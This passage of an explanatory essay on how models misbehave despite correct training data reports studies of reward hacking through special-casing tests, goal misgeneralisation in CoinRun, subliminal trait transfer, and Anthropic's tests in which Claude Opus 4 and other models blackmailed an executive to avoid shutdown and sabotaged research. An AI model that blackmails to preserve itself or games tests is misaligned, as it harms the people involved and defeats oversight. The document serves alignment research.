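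### Leela's errors in solved endgames

A trained network can do far better than those hand-set priorities. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, on endgames with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They tested every position where such a mistake was possible, treating symmetrical positions as one.

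Without search, Leela's strong network made only five mistakes in about 54,000 three-piece positions, all in endgames with a king and pawn against a king. With a search of 400 simulations per move, it made none. Leela's record with a rook is not directly comparable with the hand-set network's, because Leela only had to keep the win, not make progress towards mate.

The six endgames with four pieces were harder. They have 20.6 million positions in total, and the mistakes add up as follows:

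| Network | Without search | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, early in training | 2,061,880 (10.0%) | 171,936 (0.83%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

More training removed most of the errors, and so did search. Without search, the strong network's error rate ranged from 0.01% in endgames with a rook on each side to 0.44% in endgames with a pawn on each side.

The researchers grouped positions by the number of moves to mate or, for draws, by the longest path to mate after a losing move. The network generally erred more often on positions from smaller groups. In queen against rook endgames, only 3.4% of the tested positions were draws, and the network without search erred in 2% of these, compared with 0.15% of the winning positions. A plausible explanation is that the training data contained few positions of the rarer kinds, but the researchers did not count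 how often each kind occurred there.

With search, the remaining mistakes in this endgame were all in positions where mate was far away. In one four-piece position, two king moves win and a third only draws. The network ranked the drawing move highest, and the search took about 12,000 simulations to switch to a winning move. In another, the network ranked the right move highest, but the search switched to a wrong one because it overestimated the resulting position. It returned to the right move only after about 2,700 simulations.

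Haque, Husna and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, report similar weaknesses in chess and Go. In a five-piece chess endgame, draws were much harder for Leela to hold than wins. They also tested KataGo, a leading Go program, on 120 endgame positions where White can always win by half a point. An exact solver playing White won all 120 games against KataGo. When KataGo played White, with a small search of 100 positions per move, it lost 11 of the 120. In one position, it failed to find the only winning move even with a search of 200,000 positions.

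Neither program learned from perfect labels. Leela trained on games it played against itself, and the researchers used the endgame tables only to test it. Its mistakes could therefore come from wrong labels, rare positions or optimisation error. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train a network on every position in an endgame table and then test it on the same positions, as Jia and Rinard did with their collision-avoidance table. Neither Haque and colleagues nor Garrido Merchán ran this experiment.

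## Correct training answers followed by bad behaviour

Leela plays wrong moves when it fails to find the right ones. Language models can also misbehave on tasks that they could do properly. In reward hacking, for example, a model scores well on a task's measure without doing what the task's designers intended. The usual explanation is that a faulty score rewarded cheating during training. Researchers have tested whether cheating can arise without such a reward by training a model on examples that all end in an honest answer.

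### Honest programs written under a cheating prompt

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, used short programming problems, each with a set of test cases, one of which was wrong. One problem asked for a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, but a test gave 20 as the correct answer for 10, 20 and 0. A correct program returns 0 and fails this test. A program can pass it only by "special-casing", which means treating that input as an exception and returning 20.

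The researchers built their training data in three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote answers under a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message). The prompt told it to pass the tests "even if you must special-case your solution", or it would not get a reward. A second language model, acting as judge, classed 28% of the answers as cheating.
2. The researchers removed the cheating. They drew ten answers to each problem, kept one that the judge classed as honest, and checked the resulting set by hand.
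3. They trained GPT-4o-mini on the honest answers with the system prompt deleted, as if the model had written them in reply to an ordinary request.

After training, the model cheated significantly more often on held-out problems from the same source than it had before. A control model, trained on the same answers but with the system prompt left in place, cheated less often than it had before training. The difference between the two models must therefore come from deleting the prompt.

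The procedure is a form of context distillation, in which developers train a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. If a prompt makes a model answer in French, training on those answers without the prompt makes the model answer in French by default. The effect of a prompt that encourages cheating could be expected to transfer in the same way, but surprisingly it did so even after the researchers had removed every answer in which the model cheated.

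Azarbal and colleagues also report that this training produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on only cheating answers. The comparison is less striking because the ordinary training kept the system prompt, and a model trained that way learns to cheat when told to. Training on cheating answers with the prompt deleted produced the most cheating.

### What the reasoning contained

Each training example contained written reasoning followed by a program. The researchers had a language model classify the reasoning. Half of the examples mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an aim to pass them, and 20% identified one of them as wrong. In the smallest-of-three problem, the reasoning identified the wrong test and mentioned using a conditional statement to get round it, but the program did not do this. In another example, the reasoning concluded that the function should sometimes return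 its first number to satisfy the tests, but the program correctly returned the largest. Most examples were less suspicious. The researchers picked ten at random and judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

Their explanation is that training made reasoning about the tests more common, and that this reasoning led to cheating more often. To check that the effect was not specific to GPT-4o-mini, they trained other OpenAI models on its honest answers. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before this training. In every case, the model trained without the system prompt cheated more than the same model trained with it.

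The same data could increase cheating in one model and reduce it in another, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model reasons about passing the tests in 20% of its answers and cheats in half of those, so it cheats 10% of the time. Training on honest answers that often discuss the tests might make it reason about them in 50% of its answers and cheat in 30% of those, which would raise its overall cheating rate to 15%. A model that starts at 90% and 80% cheats 72% of the time, so if training moves it to the same 50% and 30%, its cheating rate falls to 15%. If this explanation is right, longer training might eventually reduce cheating in GPT-4o-mini too, provided it kept lowering how often the model cheats when it reasons about the tests.

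### Whether reasoning is part of the label

The most important objection is that these labels were not perfect. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss includes the reasoning as well as the program. If the reasoning takes 150 tokens and the program 50, three-quarters of the terms in the loss come from the reasoning. The label is therefore the whole text, and some of these texts contained plans that the designers would not want a model to make.

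Azarbal and colleagues claim only that the outcomes were perfectly labelled, which is true if the label applies to the final program. Developers often grade models this way. In reinforcement learning, a grader may check only the final answer, but training also makes the reasoning that preceded a well-scored answer more likely. A grader that catches every cheating program could therefore still strengthen reasoning about cheating. The experiment supports this concern only indirectly, because it used supervised training on a fixed set of answers. The same question about reasons applies to the refusal transcripts on which Anthropic trained Claude.

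Grading the reasoning as well as the answers seems the obvious remedy, but a model trained to avoid suspicious reasoning may learn to leave its plans out of the text and still carry them out. Developers would then lose a useful warning. Azarbal acknowledges that the result seems to favour grading the reasoning and that safety researchers generally regard this as off limits.

The filter also removed cheating but not ordinary bugs, so the labels were not all correct. One of the ten randomly chosen programs is supposed to count the swaps of neighbouring items needed to sort a list of 0s and 1s. Given the list 0, 1, which is already in order, it returns 1 instead of 0. There is no particular reason to think that such bugs caused the cheating seen after training, but the labels were "perfect" only in the sense that they were free of cheating.

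The dataset had only 146 examples, so the researchers could inspect much of it by hand, and they removed two or three cheating programs that the judge had missed. They had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model chose between an honest program and a special-cased one, so no judge was needed. Misclassified programs are therefore unlikely to explain the effect. But the evidence comes from a single kind of task, and the result may not hold for others.

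Filtering can also distort a dataset by changing which problems remain in it. If most of the remaining problems had offered little opportunity to cheat, discussing the tests might have been the closest the model could come to cheating, and training would have favoured it. Drawing ten answers per problem reduces this distortion, because even if the model cheats on a problem 80% of the time, the chance that at least one of the ten answers is honest is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

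The most useful missing experiment would be to train on the programs without the reasoning. If cheating still rose, something in the honest programs would have to be responsible, and if it did not, the reasoning would be the likely cause. Azarbal agreed that this test and one with rewritten reasoning would both be valuable.

Turner interprets the result as support for a broader view of reinforcement learning, in which reward strengthens the computations that led to it and does not simply give the model a goal. The experiment is better evidence for a narrower claim, that a model trained on a line of reasoning will write that kind of reasoning more often. Gradient descent makes the training text more likely through whatever parameter change is easiest, and this need not strengthen the computation that first produced the text.

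The researchers say the effect they found is "almost certainly not" the cause of cheating by deployed models, and they consider faulty rewards a likely cause. But their result is still a counterexample to the claim that a model can learn to cheat only from training that rewards cheating answers.

The test problems came from the same source as the training problems, and cheating rose without any change of prompt, so distribution shift does not explain the result. Coverage was necessarily incomplete because the test problems were new, and the task also allowed many different honest answers. "Perfect" data most commonly means that every label is right, and whether this data qualifies depends on whether the reasoning is part of the label.

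### Changing the prompt in the other direction

If deleting a prompt can make honest data harmful, changing prompts might also reduce the harm from flawed data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) changed the training prompts to ask explicitly for the bad behaviour in the data. For example, if a dataset contains programs that work only on the given test cases, the new prompts ask for programs that do that. In four settings, models trained this way learned less of the bad behaviour, with little effect on the skills they were supposed to learn. The most effective prompts were those that had most strongly produced the behaviour before training.

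A plausible explanation is that the added instruction lets the model fit the data by learning to cheat on request, so training puts less pressure on it to cheat by default. This would also explain why Azarbal and colleagues' control model did not become prone to cheating, since its training prompts still contained the instruction that had prompted the talk of passing tests.

Azarbal has since worked on a version for reinforcement learning. The model writes answers under an ordinary prompt, and the training step then pairs those answers with a prompt that contains a request to misbehave. Inoculation, by contrast, normally uses the same prompt for writing and training when the model generates its own training data.

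These methods may move bad behaviour to other contexts instead of removing it. Training on insecure code can make a model behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines GPT-4.1 after training on such code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every example. Earlier work had found that including this prompt in training reduces the harmful behaviour in standard tests. But the trained models still misbehaved under various other system prompts, some of them benign. A standard test with no system prompt could therefore miss the problem.

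### A preference passed on through numbers

Azarbal and colleagues had to consider another explanation for their result, that text written under a prompt can carry the prompt's influence even when nothing in the text refers to the prompt. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, calling it "subliminal learning", and published a version in *Nature* in 2026.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure for subliminal learning. A "teacher" model gets a system prompt telling it that it loves cats, then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. The "student" is a copy of the original model without the prompt. After training on 10,000 of the teacher's lists, the student may name cats as its favourite animal far more often than before.

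The three steps are the same as in the cheating experiment: generate data under a prompt, filter it, and train without the prompt. A person reading the cheating data could notice the mentions of tests, but no one could see any sign of cats in a list of numbers.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that traits can also pass through filtered code and reasoning. It also finds that in chains of models, each trained on the output of the one before, a trait that reaches the first student fades only slowly. *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) reports that models picked up violent tendencies from data with no references to violence.

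Experiments with favourite animals leave some doubt about what the student learns. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the teachers always favour the animal in question, so the student might acquire the preference or only a tendency to mention the animal.

### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student model starts from the same parameters as its teacher, then under suitable conditions, training it on the teacher's outputs moves it in a direction aligned with the teacher (summarised in Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*).

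The core of the argument takes a few lines. Suppose the teacher acquires its trait through a small change d in the shared starting parameters. On any input, its outputs then change by about Jd, where J is the table of slopes that gives the effect of each parameter on each output. Now train the student to match the teacher's outputs, using squared error as the loss. One step of gradient descent, with step size η, changes the student's parameters by about

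η JᵀJd

To see whether this change points the same way as the teacher's, take the dot product of the two:

d · (η JᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

The right-hand side is a square times a positive number, so it can't be negative. The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, and it moves at least partly along it whenever the two models differ at all on the training inputs. If d came from a gradient step that strengthened the trait, then, to a first approximation, a small enough step by the student cannot weaken the trait. This holds even if the inputs have no connection with the trait.

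For example, a model could have two parameters, a and b, that both start at 0. Its output on number prompts is a + b, and its score for owls is b. The teacher has learned to favour owls, so its b is 0.1. Its a is still 0, so its output on number prompts is also 0.1. A student trained to produce 0.1 on number prompts will raise a and b equally, until each is 0.05. Its owl score is then half the teacher's, although none of its training examples were about owls.

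Now suppose the student is a different model, whose output on number prompts is a − b. The same training leaves it with a = 0.05 and b = −0.05, so its owl score falls. Networks with different random starting parameters connect their outputs in different ways, so matching the teacher on one output need not move another in the teacher's direction.

The theorem applies to small steps towards the teacher's exact outputs, whereas most experiments use many steps on sampled and filtered text. It therefore explains why transfer can happen but does not predict how strong it will be. It also shows that a shared starting point can be sufficient, not that it is necessary. Cloud and colleagues did not get transfer between independently initialised models, which suggested that it might be necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is, because the student must have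 the same internal structures that turned the teacher's bias into a shift in the numbers it produced.

Tang and colleagues tested this and found that a shared starting point is not necessary. They used 160-million-parameter versions of Pythia, an open language model. Some pairs shared their initial parameters, some shared the order of their pretraining data, and some shared neither. They counted how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The controls had trained on numbers from models without the preference.

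| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise in probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial parameters only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer was more frequent than chance would predict in every row. It also occurred between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. A shared starting point clearly strengthens the effect in these experiments, but pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of sampled numbers. Most of the detailed results come from small models, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often appeared only after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

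In the cheating experiment, Azarbal and colleagues reasoned that a purely subliminal effect would not appear in other base models. Because the effect did appear in GPT-4o, they concluded that something else was involved. That inference is weaker if subliminal learning can cross between models. The visible talk of passing tests is still the more likely explanation, because it is directly related to cheating and subliminal transfer between different models tends to be weak.

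### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues regard subliminal learning as a by-product of LoRA, a common way of training adapters. In their experiments with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the effect was strongest with adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The original model named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so 1.0% of the time with a very small adapter (rank 2), 50.4% with a medium one (rank 32) and 10.3% with a large one (rank 512).

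The result also depended on the system prompt. The student that reached 50.4% had the same default prompt in training and testing. When tested with an empty prompt, it named the wolf only 12.9% of the time.

Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia when they trained all the parameters, so the effect can occur without adapters. Nief and colleagues' evidence that it is fragile still holds for the models they tested. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation that does not depend on the wording of the data. The teacher's system prompt has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity, and the student learns to add a similar vector.

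### What filtering can remove

A filter that reads examples one at a time can remove every mention of an animal, but not a signal that lies in how often harmless items occur. Suppose the original model includes the number 087 in 1% of its lists, and an owl-loving teacher includes it in 2%. In 10,000 lists from each, the number would appear about 100 times for the original model and 200 times for the teacher. Every list is a reasonable answer to its prompt, so the filter has nothing to reject. Someone could see the difference only by comparing the teacher's whole collection with one from the original model.

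Tang and colleagues tested whether such frequencies are enough. They recorded how often the teacher began its lists with each number, then replaced every number in another set of lists with a random draw from those frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in the order. The new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier researchers had found that shuffling the teacher's numbers across its replies removed most of the effect in larger chat models. The signal seems to lie mainly in the numbers' frequencies in some models and in their order in others, so no single cleaning method is likely to work for all of them.

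A more drastic method is to skip the tokens on which the teacher and the untrained student would make different predictions. According to Nief and colleagues, this eliminated the effect in work by Schrodi and colleagues. However, developers usually train a student on a teacher's output because they want it to learn some of those differences, so skipping them all would defeat the purpose.

Filtering is harder still when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. The text may mention no animals even when the teacher's probabilities for the next word favour an animal name. In one experiment, Tang and colleagues used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and excluded 43 tokens that spell animal names. When teacher and student came from the same model, this sharply reduced the transfer of a preference for bears but did not eliminate it. Some of the remaining transfer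 may have come from related words that were still in the data.

The labels in the number experiments are correct by the usual standard, because any list of three-digit numbers is a valid answer to a request for random ones. The data are not perfect in another sense, because the input doesn't determine the answer. The teacher can choose among many valid answers, and those choices can carry information. If the teachers answered single-digit multiplication questions with a bare number, and a filter kept only correct answers, a cat-loving teacher and a neutral one would give the same answer to every question that remained. The two datasets could differ only in which questions remained, and they would be identical if both teachers answered every question correctly. The number data also contain no questions about animals, so they are imperfect in coverage and in how well training matches use.

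### The coin at the end of the level

An older experiment produced bad behaviour from correct rewards in a simpler way, using video games instead of language models. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and tries to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The coin earned 10 points and nothing else earned any. The designers wanted the agents to reach the coin, so the reward was correct throughout training.

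In every training level, however, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but acts as though pursuing a different goal. They distinguish it from an ordinary loss of ability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies.

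"Reach the coin" and "go to the right" earn the same reward in every training level, so the rewards don't favor either rule. The agent's built-in biases determine which one it learns, as they did for the two rules of binary addition that differ only when a carry runs through more than 20 columns. Moving right is probably easier for this kind of network to learn.

The agents picked up many coins, since a coin placed at random often lies on their path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later version of the experiment, in which a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. A success rate of nearly 60% is therefore weak evidence that an agent is trying to reach the coin.

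The same thing happened in other games. Agents that learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In a second maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. This choice isn't clearly a mistake, because the training rewards did not specify whether the goal was the colour or the shape.

Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of the same CoinRun agent had learned different things. The actor chooses the moves, while the critic estimates how much reward will follow and guides the actor's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

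CoinRun's training data was "perfect" in the first sense, because the reward was right in every training level. But the data was incomplete, since no training level had a coin in the middle, and it didn't match the conditions in which the agent was used. Azarbal and colleagues contrast this with their own experiment, in which the test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems.

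Better coverage largely solved the problem in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents were much more likely to pursue it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents could find coins anywhere after training that varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level. Mazes needed more variety, because agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area. Both remedies depended on the researchers knowing which feature to vary.

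## Claude's blackmail in tests and the claim that internet text caused it

Almost all of Anthropic's safety training for its Claude 4 models consisted of conversations with users. This left a gap much like the coins missing from the middle of CoinRun's levels. When testers gave one of the models, Claude Opus 4, control of an email account in 2025, it attempted blackmail. Anthropic later attributed this to internet text about evil AI, which would mean that bad data caused the behaviour.

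### The blackmail test

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Willison quotes an early description of the test from the safety document that Anthropic published with the Claude 4 models. Claude Opus 4 received emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

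Anthropic then ran a larger study that tested 16 models from several developers for what it calls agentic misalignment, in which models that can act through tools such as email take harmful actions. In one scenario, the model controls a fictional company's email system and learns that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Johnson in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

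These percentages come from tests in which researchers gave each model a goal, a threat to that goal and the means to blackmail someone, so they don't measure how often models blackmail people in ordinary use. Anthropic said it had not seen the behaviour outside such tests. Models from several developers did the same thing, so the cause is probably something their training had in common, which could be internet text or similar post-training.

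The models blackmailed knowingly. In one typical example, a model whose assigned goal was to serve American interests reasoned that a shutdown would prevent it from doing so. It acknowledged that using the affair could count as blackmail, then decided that the stakes were high enough to justify it.

### Three explanations

Anthropic published its explanation on 8 May 2026. In a statement on X, quoted in *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* (Vermes, 2026), the company said the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". It added that post-training had made the behaviour neither worse nor better.

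The technical report is more cautious. In it, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, consider three explanations:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless accidentally encouraged blackmail.
2. Other training, such as training for capabilities, taught Claude habits that carried over badly.
3. Safety training had a gap, and in situations it did not cover, Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

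They now think the third is largely responsible. Their safety training had worked well enough for models that mostly chatted, but it included almost no examples of a model using tools. They suggest that Claude took the test's prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. They think it most likely learned this behavior from science fiction.

The third explanation therefore has two parts, a gap in safety training and bad expectations from pretraining, and the statement on X emphasised the second. An example with invented numbers shows how they combine. Suppose pretraining leaves the odds of blackmail at 1 to 2 (a 33% chance), and extra stories about evil AI would raise them to 2 to 1 (67%). Safety training divides the odds by 1,000 in conversations but has no effect when the model controls an email account. In conversations, the stories raise the chance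 from 0.05% to 0.2%, which testers could easily miss. With an email account, they raise it from 33% to 67%. Removing the stories would then halve the chance of blackmail, while extending safety training to email would cut it from 67% to 0.2%.

In pretraining, the label is whatever word comes next in the text, so stories about evil AI are not mislabeled, and a model that correctly predicts the villain's next line has made no error. The tic-tac-toe model that Douglas and colleagues trained on every possible game had a similar problem. It learned to predict players' moves accurately, but its users wanted good moves.

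### Evidence for a gap

To test whether post-training had caused the behaviour, Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of post-training on a smaller model. The rate of misaligned actions fell slightly and then levelled off. Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence against the first two explanations. It is reasonable evidence against the first, but the reinforcement learning in this run used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about whether training for capabilities caused the behaviour.

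They also found that models given pretraining and a little supervised fine-tuning, but no reinforcement learning, blackmailed in more than 60% of runs. Rewards for capabilities are therefore not necessary for the behaviour, though one doubt remains. The fine-tuning transcripts came from an earlier reinforcement-learning run, and a model can pick up traits from another model's text, as in subliminal learning.

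The researchers also tested whether more varied safety training would help. They took ordinary conversations in which a user makes a harmful request and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the request, and the users' messages stayed the same. Models trained on a mixture that included these conversations improved faster on the misalignment tests, by a small but significant margin. This supports the idea of a gap, since the added material contained no lessons about blackmail or evil AI.

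Further support comes from a test in which the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 several versions of a scenario where the AI could sabotage cancer research, changing only the AI's name. The model misbehaved much more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, although the rate for Claude was still quite high. Safety training seems to have tied good behaviour partly to a character named Claude. The result does not show where the misbehaviour under other names came from, and the test involved sabotage, not blackmail.

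### Stories of well-behaved AIs

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change what models expect of AIs in general. They had a language model write fictional stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on a generic set of chat transcripts. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less than one that had only the chat transcripts, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail or anything else in the tests.

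A larger collection combined stories with documents that discussed the constitution in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Training on this collection reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% of runs. The rate kept falling as the researchers added documents, up to about 350 million tokens, the largest collection they tried.

These experiments are good evidence that text of the kind used in pretraining can affect blackmail, but weaker evidence about which feature of the text is responsible. In the first experiment, the comparison model skipped the extra stage instead of being trained on an equal number of stories without AIs. The researchers also added about 12,000 stories that modelled good mental health, such as handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. These reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, but the researchers note that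 any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

### Refusals with and without reasons

The most direct remedy was to train Claude on correct behaviour in similar tests. The researchers generated scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal unethically, collected Claude's answers and kept only those in which it refused to act unethically. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these transcripts and measured its average rate of misbehaviour across tests for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

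| Additional training | Amount of text | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Every transcript in the second row ends with the right decision in a situation much like the test, but training on these transcripts removed less than a third of the misbehaviour. For the third row, the researchers added a system prompt instructing the model to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and respect established rules. They deleted the prompt before training. Results were similar when they cut all the datasets to 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

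This is the same procedure Azarbal and colleagues used in the experiment where training on honest answers led to cheating, except that here the deleted prompt encouraged good behaviour. In both experiments, the final answers were acceptable and the reasoning before them affected what the model learned.

One pair of transcripts shows what changed. In a scenario without the added prompt, an AI that inspects ships declines to sabotage a rival system. It spends most of its answer on how the rival's methods endanger vessels and only briefly explains why it declines. In a scenario with the prompt, an AI about to lose out under an unfair performance measure also declines to cheat. It explains that changing the data would be falsification, then proposes to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. A grader who checks only whether the AI cheated would give both answers full marks.

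The advice in the last row is less like the test because the user, not the AI, faces the dilemma, and the AI helps to think it through. In one example, a security engineer at a power company asks how far automatic defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold and suggests ways to speed up approval without giving up human oversight. Training on 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and it produced better behaviour on a broader assessment. The result depended on the quality of the answers. When the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%.

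### What a remedy can show about a cause

If changing the training data fixes a fault, that does not prove the data caused it. Zarechnev's small networks learned to add more reliably when their training included more sums with long carries, even though earlier networks had not learned their errors from wrong sums. Similarly, training Claude on stories about good AIs might reduce blackmail whether the behavior came from stories about evil AIs, stories about human blackmailers or a drive that Claude acquired in post-training.

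The blackmail could plausibly have come from stories about humans. The test scenario includes an affair, a threat and a person with the power to remove that threat, and in fiction such details usually lead to blackmail. A model that had never read about an evil AI might continue the plot the same way, with the AI in the place of a threatened employee.

*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, whose title refers to the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about, raises a related objection. The research linked from Anthropic's statement on X is mostly about training methods that improve Claude's behaviour, so it does not establish that such writing caused the blackmail. This is a fair criticism of the statement, but the technical report does contain some relevant evidence. Its experiments with stories show that what a model learns from documents can affect blackmail even after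 chat training.

A direct test would be to remove text about evil AI from the pretraining data, leave everything else the same and measure blackmail in the resulting model. Kutasov and colleagues instead began all their experiments with models that had already finished pretraining on ordinary text.

### Removing and adding text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues came closer in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens of text. One learned from ordinary text. For another, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most text about AI, which affected about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

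The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. For example, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. One group of questions came from articles and podcasts, and the invented documents covered similar situations. The other group came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for it.

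| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The first two rows are the best evidence for Anthropic's claim, because ordinary text about AI made a model choose misaligned actions more often. But the model trained on very little text about AI still chose them in 31% and 22% of cases, so such text cannot be the whole explanation. The filter removed neutral and favourable text about AI as well as stories about evil machines, so the experiment does not show which kind caused the increase.

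Adding more bad examples raised the rate by only six points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. Adding good examples reduced it by more than 30 points on both, a much larger change than removing the text about AI. The lack of good examples in the ordinary text seems to have mattered more than the text about AI it contained. Many of the good documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, and the filtered model had seen hardly any text of this kind.

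After post-training, the model pretrained on good examples still did best. With a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless, it made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. But the model that had read extra documents about badly behaved AIs now also did better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

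Their announcement of the study, also titled *Alignment Pretraining*, reports another result that fits Anthropic's third explanation. When the researchers trained the finished models further on harmless data, the effects of safety training weakened and the models moved back towards their earlier rates of misalignment, so expectations from pretraining can evidently persist even when later training masks them.

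These small models answered multiple-choice questions, and choosing at random would give a rate of 50%, close to the 45% and 51% in the table. The researchers trained each model only once because of the cost. None of the models was capable enough for a realistic blackmail test.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used a larger model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini, and did test for blackmail. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AIs, trained another on the same amount about bad AIs, and gave a third neither set. All three then went through reasoning training on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

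On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. The models trained on good and bad documents behaved similarly on most of the conversational tests. Blackmail was one of two exceptions, and there the model trained on good documents behaved better. But on every conversational test, including blackmail, the model trained on bad documents did at least as well as the model trained on neither. When the models had to act through tools, their average scores did not differ significantly.

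OpenAI's researchers have no firm explanation, but they suggest that both kinds of documents made questions of alignment more prominent to the model, which then learned good behaviour more easily. The result still counts against the simple version of Anthropic's claim, because hundreds of millions of tokens about misbehaving AIs did not make this model more likely to blackmail. But the model had already been trained on ordinary internet text, so the experiment does not show what would happen if that text had contained no evil AIs.

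Other experiments have found the expected effect on narrower behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work in which models cheated more after training on documents stating that language models often cheat on their tasks, and less after training on documents stating the opposite. A more ambitious proposal, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), adds first-person reflections on values to about 10% of pretraining documents to develop the desired character from the start of training.

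### How easily later training overrides documents

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) measured how well such effects survive later training. Their models, with up to 110 billion parameters, assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. They midtrained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter whose rules for sharing out work don't include cost, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.

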